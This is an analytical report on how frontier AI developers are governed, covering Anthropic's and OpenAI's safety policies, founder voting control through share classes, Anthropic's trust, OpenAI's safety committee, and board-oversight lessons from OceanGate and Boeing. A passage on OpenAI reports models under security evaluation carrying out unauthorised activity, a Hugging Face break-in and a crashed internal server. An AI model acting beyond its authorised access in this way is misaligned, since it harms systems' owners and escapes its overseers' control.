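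Anthropic has also made smaller changes to its policy. It once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. The company wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, according to the change notes on its website (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 it decided that its main security standard did not need to protect against sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that stage. Such insiders include a senior employee working for a foreign intelligence service, so this change bears directly on the risk of compromise. Other amendments have added checks. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

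OpenAI also changed the list of dangers it tests for. It stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk when it adopted its current framework, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Such a change can matter more than a single release decision because it affects every later model. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can debate them.

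### Nine hours in September

Leaders can also make public commitments on a company's behalf, outside any framework. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on developers to make models more capable at a slower rate so that safety work could keep up. The heads of two rival developers agreed within hours.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. An hour later Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then the chairman of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said that the details needed work. Zuckerberg and Liang were not among these four leaders.

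Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei had promised this access. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, and said that the company would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz recorded no specific commitment from Musk or Hassabis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone. Altman's September statement was compatible with that position but went further.

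Amodei did not need to change Anthropic's framework to make this call, because the policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should. Since that choice is left to the company, the policy does not require it to keep going slowly either. David Sacks, a former Trump official, publicly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the whole thing was an attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season stunt.

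An October roadmap from Anthropic set 15 January 2027 as the date for a policy on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators embedded in the company had started work by November. They can inspect and warn, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that evaluators like these have no power to stop anything. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). But in *Part 2* he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic can therefore keep building more capable models and using them internally, where outsiders see the least.

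The four people who shifted the industry's declared position in a day were all under the same pressure, so the shift is weaker evidence that individual leaders matter than it appears. Members of Congress wanted action before the midterm elections, and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Another chief executive in Altman's position might well have replied in the same way. Amodei's part is harder to explain by circumstances, because he went first, and a developer that slows down alone risks falling behind the others.

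### The case for one decider

Letting one person decide has advantages. If a model starts breaking into other computers, someone must be able to shut it down without calling a meeting. It is also clearer who is responsible, whereas people who jointly approve a release that goes wrong can blame each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a named person, rather than a committee, to own each consequential decision and be able to explain later why they made it.

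The need for speed is a much better argument for letting one person stop a model than for letting one person release it. Delaying a launch by a week costs money and can sometimes do harm, for instance if the model would have helped people fix security flaws. But the company can still launch the following week, whereas it may not be able to undo the harm from a mistaken launch.

Clear responsibility also has limits. Knowing who made a decision helps outsiders ask questions, but Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if no correction can follow, "the name is decoration". The person deciding may also own a large stake in the company and may hear mostly from people who want the launch to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each decision to be challenged before it takes effect by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome. They also want the power to stop a model to have been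 used or tested.

One person can be responsible for a decision to go ahead while several others have the power to block it. Before a rocket launch, the controller at each station can hold the countdown. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it, and managers are not allowed to punish them for doing so. Anthropic takes a small step in this direction by requiring two decision-makers. OpenAI could take a similar step by letting its Safety Advisory Group veto a release.

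Reviewers with a veto may block too much, because they may be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar problem with surgeons, who can keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging a decision by the evidence available at the time and how the decision-maker responded to warnings, whatever the outcome. Another option is a temporary veto. The evaluators in the example above could have their extra month, after which the launch would go ahead unless they had found something worse.

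## Founder control through votes and share classes

A board that lets its evaluators delay a launch can later take that power away, so it matters who picks the board. At most companies, the shareholders do. At five of the six frontier developers, founders of the company or its parent have more votes than all other shareholders combined. This is founder control, the ability of a founder or founding group to decide shareholder votes, whatever share of the company they own. OpenAI is the exception because its nonprofit appoints the directors.

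Founder control usually comes from multi-class shares, a structure in which some classes carry more votes than others, or votes on different matters.

### How 13% of a company becomes 60% of the votes

In a company with 100 million shares, a founder might own 13 million with ten votes each, while other people own the remaining 87 million with one vote each.

Founder: 13 million × 10 = 130 million votes

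Everyone else: 87 million × 1 = 87 million votes

Founder's share of the votes: 130 ÷ (130 + 87) = 59.9%

The founder can elect every director even if everyone else objects. With ten votes a share to everyone else's one, anyone who owns more than one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%, has a majority of the votes. But the founder gets only 13% of the profits and bears 13% of the losses. If the founder insists on a project that loses $1 billion, the founder loses $130 million and the other shareholders, who could not have stopped it, lose $870 million.

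Issuing new shares barely weakens this kind of control. If the company raises money by selling 10 million new one-vote shares, the founder's share of the votes falls only to 57.3%, and the company would have to sell 43 million to bring it down to half. The founder's own sales are a bigger threat, since ten-vote shares normally turn into one-vote shares when they change hands. A founder who sold 5 million of the 13 million would be left with 80 million votes against other shareholders' 92 million. Founders who want to sell or give away most of their shares and still run the company need another way to keep control.

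### Who has control at each developer

| Developer | Who can decide a shareholder vote | Where the votes come from |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Ten-vote shares |
| SpaceXAI | Musk | SpaceX shares with extra votes |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together | Ten-vote shares in Alphabet |
| DeepSeek | Liang | A very large stake |
| Anthropic | Any four of seven founders | One special share |
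| OpenAI | No founder | The nonprofit appoints the directors |

Meta closely resembles the invented company. Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta and held about 61% of the votes, according to its 2025 proxy statement, the document a company sends to shareholders before they vote. Directors could have objected to his plan to commit $100 billion or more to computing capacity, but he could have replaced them at the next annual meeting.

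In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, planned a class of non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could donate most of his wealth without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial. According to a Fortune headline that appeared beside Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta more recently created another class of stock after Zuckerberg told directors that he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions.

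When SpaceX was a private company, its filings with the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses its satellites, showed that Musk held nearly four-fifths of the votes and less than half of the equity. The merger with xAI and the June 2026 listing will have changed both figures. Because SpaceXAI is part of SpaceX, investors who worry about its AI models can vote only on the directors of the whole company, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

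At Alphabet, the founders who control the vote do not run AI. Page and Brin, who started Google, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes, but neither has a majority alone. Both gave up their management posts in 2019 but remain directors. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, so he lacks the votes to protect his position, as do Pichai and Kavukcuoglu. Page and Brin could together have any of the three replaced.

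DeepSeek has never sold shares to the public, so it publishes much less than a listed company. Chinese company records from early 2025 showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of it. That figure predates the 2026 funding round, which left him in control. His votes seem to come mostly from his ownership stake, so he would also bear most of the financial cost of a bad decision.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

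In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special share class for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data analysis company, went public in 2020 with a share class that keeps its three founders' share of the votes just under half. Anthropic's version gives its founders slightly more than half. Anthropic's public offering closed on 20 November, when the company announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

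| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
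| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

A large investment brings very little influence under this arrangement. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* that Amazon and Google together stood to own more than a quarter of Anthropic. Their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, but become Class A shares if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

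The stake held by Anthropic's founders is close to the one in the invented example. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites an amended prospectus for a company total of 13.1 billion shares, and Anthropic later enlarged the sale by roughly 300 million shares. The founders therefore own about 12.5% of the company, and they would have about 59% of the votes if each of their shares carried the usual ten votes.

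But each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. That would leave the group with about 2.5% of the company, and ten-vote shares would then give them only about 20% of the votes. Class F instead carries 50.1% of the general vote regardless of how much the founders own. Lichtenberg reported that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say, and new share sales cannot dilute it. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so for now the seven have at least 56% of the general vote when they agree.

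The founders hold Class F through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, so any four of them control the share, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei has less formal power over shareholder votes than Zuckerberg does, because he needs the support of three of the other six members, who include his sister.

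If the founders cannot form a majority, Class F's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, for example, 60% of Class F's votes do too and the proposal passes, so ordinary shareholders decide the matter. When all seven founders vote yes or no, one side has at least four people, so a deadlock requires an abstention or a choice among several options. A deadlock is more likely once a founder leaves, because six people can divide evenly. The rule gives the founders a good reason to settle their disagreements in private.

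Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the voting rule as a majority of the continuing founders. If so, and only three founders remained, two of them could control just over half of the votes, and those two might be the Amodeis.

*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the seven can also name ranked successors, whose names stay confidential. If the expiry rule counts only the original seven, as Lichtenberg's account suggests, successors could not keep Class F in place indefinitely. Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began in 2021, and in October 2026 the company still called him a co-founder, but he is not in the LLC and has no say over the share.

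### Which groups can do what at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders' Class F shares carry votes in the election of every director the trust does not choose, while the trust's Class T shares are excluded from general shareholder votes.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Elect or remove the trust's directors | The trust |
| Elect the other directors | Any four founders |
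| Pass an ordinary shareholder proposal | Any four founders |
| Amend the charter or merge with another company | A majority of the board, and then the founders |
| Take away the trust's powers | Probably the founders and the employees |

Before the listing, the trust chose the directors for four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. But one of those four seats had been empty since May, which left the trust without a majority. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei and the two other directors elected by shareholders could therefore have carried an ordinary decision against the trust's three directors.

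Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, the board normally has to propose a charter amendment before shareholders can approve it. The founders alone can vote down almost any amendment the trust's directors propose, but they cannot pass one that those directors refuse to propose. The same is true of mergers. Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights, so an ordinary amendment could not strip Class T of its powers without the trust's consent.

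However, when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The thresholds have been hard to establish. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quoted an earlier charter in which one of the alternative tests was 85% of the general vote, excluding the trust's shares, but doubted that this was the mechanism Anthropic had described. In the charter in force in early October 2026, loops found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. The override provision was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

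If Class F votes count, they make any such threshold easier for the founders to reach. To get 85% of the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from Class A's 49.9%. That is about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which the founders own.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The prospectus is consistent with this reading, but its cover does not confirm it. Anthropic wrote there only that Class E votes on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The most natural explanation is that the founders need a Class E vote to weaken the trust, which would make the employees a check on the founders as well as a possible ally.

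The strength of that check depends on the staff. They work for the founders, who influence their pay and careers, and many chose Anthropic because they trusted its leaders. At OpenAI in 2023, employees helped reverse a board decision by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its employees a formal version of that power, and they could use it against the trust in a dispute over a popular chief executive. But if the founders had lost the staff's confidence, employees could refuse to support them, and the founders would then be unable to get rid of the trust.

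When Class F ends, the trust will still choose most of the directors, because Class T has no expiry date, and Class A shareholders will elect the rest. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms. An investor who buys a lot of shares will therefore be unable to replace all the shareholder-elected directors at one meeting. For now, the structure exempts Anthropic from some of the stock exchange's rules on boards. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which listed companies normally reserve for independent directors.

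### How companies fare under founder control

Economists have mostly studied whether this kind of control is good for shareholders. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a list of American companies with two classes of voting shares from the mid-1990s to 2002. Insiders at these companies held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity on average. Investors valued a company more highly relative to its assets when insiders owned more of its equity, and less highly when they held more of its votes.

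This makes sense if ownership makes people careful with a company's money, while votes protect them from the consequences of wasting it. Another possible explanation is that founders of weaker companies work harder to protect themselves. Gompers and colleagues tried to rule this out by using facts fixed early in a company's life, such as whether it bore a person's name, to predict which companies would have two classes of shares. The estimates were similar but less certain.

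*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that, in a sample of American companies with two share classes, a wider gap between insiders' votes and their ownership went with higher pay for the chief executive and more acquisitions that reduced the share price. Investors also put a lower value on each dollar of cash held by companies with a wider gap, apparently because they expected insiders to misuse some of it. The average gap in the Gompers data was about 20 percentage points, compared with nearly 50 at Meta and more than 40 at Anthropic.

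A company's age matters too. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, compared American companies that had two share classes with similar companies that had one, using listings since 1980. The companies with two classes were worth more when they first sold shares, but that advantage disappeared after roughly six to nine years and tended to become a disadvantage later. Investors may well be happy to back a founder with a good idea, but less happy if they still can't remove that person fifteen years later.

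Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found results more favourable to founders. Lichtenberg reported his finding that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Three years is too short to show the decline that Cremers and colleagues found, so both results can be right. Investors may also accept extra votes only for the most promising founders. In 2025, 41% of all companies that listed in the United States had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

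Founders can also control a private company by keeping the chief executive's job and a majority of the board. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) examined 6,130 American startups and found that each form of control was associated with a valuation about 17% to 22% lower. The pattern came mainly from startups at least three years old. His explanation was that founders who refuse to share control have trouble attracting money and skilled people. Frontier developers do not seem to have that trouble. Investors put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic in November even though they could not win any vote against united founders.

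Alphabet and Meta are big exceptions to the averages. Alphabet listed in 2004 and Meta in 2012, so both are well past the age at which founder control starts to look costly, yet both are among the most valuable companies in the world.

### Should founder control expire?

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that founders' extra voting power should not last indefinitely. The best person to lead a company at its listing may not be the best twenty years later, when the technology has changed and the founder has aged. Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping voting control, so they bear a shrinking share of the cost of their mistakes. The paper's examples include Sumner Redstone, who in his nineties still controlled about 80% of the votes at the media company Viacom with about a tenth of the equity, while people close to him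 fought in court over whether he was mentally competent.

Bebchuk and Kastiel did not expect founders to give up control voluntarily. If ending a founder's control would make a company worth $10 billion more, a founder who owns 5% would gain $500 million and might reasonably prefer to keep the power. The other shareholders would miss out on $9.5 billion and could not force the change. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore proposed that extra votes should end on a fixed date, perhaps ten or fifteen years after listing, unless shareholders with no ties to the founder vote to extend them.

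In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, compared 157 companies that had listed with two share classes, about half of which had set an expiry date for that structure. Seven or more years after listing, companies with no expiry date traded at a substantial discount to the others. Founders who accepted an expiry date may already have been better at running companies, so the date may not explain all of the difference.

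The usual argument against an expiry date on founder control is that founders need protection to invest for the long term. Page and Brin told investors in 2004 that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly targets. A founder with three years of control left might also cancel a project that needs ten years. The argument has some force for a company that spends years on research before it earns anything, but it better supports setting a distant expiry date than having none. Shareholders could extend the term of a founder whose long projects were working, and a distant date would not affect the early years, when patience matters most.

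Anthropic's expiry rule depends on how many founders remain and has no fixed date, so Class F could last for decades. Share prices rose when older founders died, which suggests that investors may well tire of Anthropic's founders before then. A fixed expiry date would pass control of Meta to ordinary investors, who may care more or less than Zuckerberg about things other than profit, whereas at Anthropic the trust would still elect most of the board.

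None of these studies of founder control measures safety. The nearest evidence concerns pollution, another harm that falls on people outside the company. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared the toxic emissions of 194 listed American companies between 1998 and 2002. Those under family control polluted less, particularly when their operations were concentrated in one area. Berrone and colleagues thought that families cared about their reputation among their neighbours and would give up some profit to protect it. Founders who have tied their names to safe AI might do the same. But factories had to report their emissions every year, so neighbours could see who was polluting. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the risks a developer takes with its models.

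## Board and trustee oversight of leaders' safety decisions

Outsiders can't see how much risk a developer takes with its models, so they depend on directors and trustees who have inside access. To oversee a safety-relevant decision, directors and trustees need to hear about it, and any evidence against it, while they can still affect it. They need enough expertise to tell a sound safety argument from a weak one, and enough independence that opposing the chief executive doesn't threaten their income or career. They also need the power to change the decision, either directly or by replacing the person who made it.

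Oversight can fail if just one of these is missing. In the earlier example of a worrying test result a week before launch, the evaluators have information and expertise, but their managers control their careers and they can't stop the launch. An economist on the board might have independence and power but never hear about the result.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee

In October 2025 California's attorney general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for promises from the company. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025), the OpenAI Foundation keeps its power over who sits on the company's board, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create most new classes of shares that vote on directors.

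Replacing the company's board so that a new one can replace Altman would be a slow and drastic way to settle a dispute over one model. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees individual decisions. It can halt a release or order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation.

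The scope of the approval right is unclear because the contract that creates it is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has never said what it counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum covers model development as well as deployment, but halting a release is the only drastic step it mentions. The committee's power over training and internal use may be as strong as its power over releases, or much weaker.

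The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot be a director of OpenAI, but he can attend all its board meetings and see whatever its directors regularly see. O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the other three members were OpenAI directors, among them Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman had left the committee the year before. Kolter and Nakasone gave the committee expertise in AI and computer security, but most of its members were directors of the company they were checking.

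Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he later advised the US government's AI testing centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, and in his government job he will take no part in model evaluations or anything to do with OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice had announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board, and his arrival fulfilled that promise too.

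Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page. If the other two, Kolter and Christiano, wanted to replace the company's directors after a safety dispute, they would need four of those nine to vote with them, assuming a simple majority is enough. Those four would be voting on a board they sit on themselves, and one of the nine is Altman. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thought the agreement offered more protection than earlier proposals, but said of the directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

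The memorandum's remedies for this are mild. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties, which the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers teach. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain thinks this may create conflicts of interest, but both men could well meet the memorandum's definition of independence.

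### Has the committee stopped anything?

The committee has delayed releases. Kolter would not discuss this with O'Brien in 2025 because its proceedings are confidential, but he had to answer questions in May 2026 as a witness in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that overseers at a frontier developer have changed a safety decision. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or for how long, so they can't tell whether any of its requests significantly burdened the company.

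The committee may have played no part in other cautious decisions. OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the requirements of the company's safety framework.

The Hugging Face break-in was a harder test, and most of what went wrong happened far below board level. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this. OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation afterwards.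 The power to halt a release would not have helped in June, because OpenAI was testing these models and not releasing them.

The committee's weakest point looks to be its access to information. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff, though the Foundation has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". A few part-time members without staff will mostly learn what the company's managers choose to tell them. The coalition is hardly neutral, but it isn't hostile to the arrangement. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

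### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less involved in individual decisions because it acts mainly through the directors it elects. Popular AI reports that the prospectus explicitly denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they have the veto described earlier when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies on the risks from other companies' models. Otherwise, a trustee who objects to a release has to persuade the directors or replace them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) is therefore mostly wrong to say that the trust can stop company decisions. Even the board's role in a release is uncertain. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board.

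Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which they now do "in consultation with the company". They are paid only for their time and service, as Anthropic repeated when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined in July 2026. Ordinary directors often receive shares, so trustees have less to lose financially from a delayed product. The short terms are a weakness, however, because a trustee who makes trouble needs the other trustees' support again within a year, and Anthropic's managers will probably get to give their opinion.

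Only Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, remains from the original five trustees. The others are now Bernanke, the foreign policy specialist Richard Fontaine, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. None of them made a career in AI safety research. Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, and he now sits on OpenAI's committee. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

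Trustees could make up for this by choosing directors who know the subject, but so far they have mostly chosen business leaders. loops lists Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. A fourth, the software executive Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. Narasimhan's experience may be useful, because drug companies regularly hold back products until trials show they are safe. But if Amodei told the board that a model's strange behaviour in a test was harmless, none of the three could easily check the claim without help from Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators.

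Critics usually question how much power the trust has. A forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, since shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under unpublished terms. Anthropic had already explained that it allowed the override because the trust was an experiment and the company needed some way to fix a bad design. The majority required for an override would rise as the trust gained power.

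The trust has since appointed directors, which answers part of this criticism. An override that needs the support of the founders and perhaps the employees would also be hard to use quietly during a dispute. But the trustees have not fully used their power. They left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months, although they could have filled it without anyone else's agreement.

The trust is not publicly known to have blocked a release, removed a director or forced a change of policy. The trustees did comment publicly at the end of Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report, and the company plans to publish such a report every year (Anthropic, 2026). When Zachary Robinson left the trust, he said in the company's announcement that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". The trust may have had nothing to stop, or its private advice may have been enough, but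 outsiders cannot distinguish either case from one in which the trust defers to the founders.

### What independent and expert directors change

Economists have found less benefit from independent directors than one might expect. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) found that unprofitable American companies tended to add independent directors, but found no sign that doing so helped. Investors still seem to value at least some independent directors. *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010), an event study, found that share prices fell by 0.85% on average when an independent director died suddenly.

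One explanation is that outsiders are only useful if they can find out what is going on. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested this in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, using American rules from the early 2000s that forced many companies to add outside directors. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and got worse at those where information was hard to get. A frontier developer is surely in the second group, because much of what matters for safety is in internal test results that take specialist knowledge to interpret.

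In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that boards with a larger share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results, and paid them more. Founders who have run their companies from the start will nearly always have boards like this. Anthropic's trust partly addresses the problem by electing some of the company's directors.

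Expert directors can make oversight worse if they share the managers' appetite for risk. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that American banks whose independent directors knew more about finance took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it. These directors may have understood that shareholders gain from risk when governments rescue failing banks. An AI researcher who joins a board out of excitement about the technology could be a poor check on it, so a developer needs directors who understand the models and care about harm to outsiders.

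Very little of this research measures safety. One exception is *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021), a study of medical product recalls by Wowak, Ball and colleagues. Companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls about 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards. This suggests that a board's membership can affect how fast a company admits to a dangerous fault, though other differences between the companies might explain some of the gap.

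### OceanGate

OceanGate ran tourist dives to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. In June 2023 Titan imploded, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The US Coast Guard concluded in an August 2025 report that the deaths were preventable.

People around Rush knew about the danger. David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, wrote a report in 2018 about problems with the vessel, and OceanGate fired him. The Coast Guard found that the company used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. During a 2022 expedition, people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced, and sensors recorded a change in how the hull behaved under pressure. OceanGate kept diving without investigating properly. Lochridge had the information and expertise to judge the vessel, but he had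 no power to ground it, and Rush could fire him.

Investigators found glaring differences between OceanGate's written safety procedures and what its people did, which is a reason not to put too much trust in an AI developer's well-written safety framework. Rush also rode in Titan himself, and sharing the danger did not make him careful. This is relevant because founders of AI developers sometimes point out that a catastrophe would hurt them too.

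The comparison has limits. OceanGate was a tiny company whose vessel no independent body had certified, and it could replace a troublesome employee with little public notice. Frontier developers employ thousands of people, who can easily find work at a competitor, and a senior safety researcher's resignation makes the news. Someone in Lochridge's position at OpenAI or Anthropic would have a better chance of being heard, but no more formal power to stop the chief executive.

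### Boeing's board before and after the crashes

Almost all of Boeing's directors were independent, and they had full authority over the chief executive, but they had no regular way to learn about safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program had pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

Boeing shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where the company is incorporated. They had first used a legal right to inspect company records, so they could describe in detail what the board did. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. Employees had no established way to get safety complaints to the directors. After the first crash, according to the complaint, the board treated the matter largely as a public relations problem. In September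 2021 the court refused to dismiss the main claims against the directors. For that ruling it had to assume that the shareholders' account was true, and the case never went to trial. The directors settled for $237.5 million, paid by their insurers, without admitting wrongdoing.

By then Boeing had created a permanent board safety committee, in August 2019, and the settlement required it to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The board now formally met all four conditions. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Experts appointed by the aviation regulator also found that senior managers and other employees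 saw the company's safety culture quite differently.

A board committee can act only on the information it receives, and at Boeing reports had to pass from the factory floor through many layers of managers. OpenAI's staff similarly saw their models' unauthorised activity weeks before anyone understood it. Boeing also had a regulator that could ground its aircraft whatever the directors thought, and AI developers mostly lack a regulator with comparable power. Boeing's new committee may have prevented other accidents, but the record would not show them.

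### The duty to monitor

The Boeing lawsuit rested on the Caremark rule, named after a 1996 Delaware case about a health-care company that had paid doctors illegally for referrals. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*, holding directors liable if they utterly failed to create any such system or consciously ignored the one they had.

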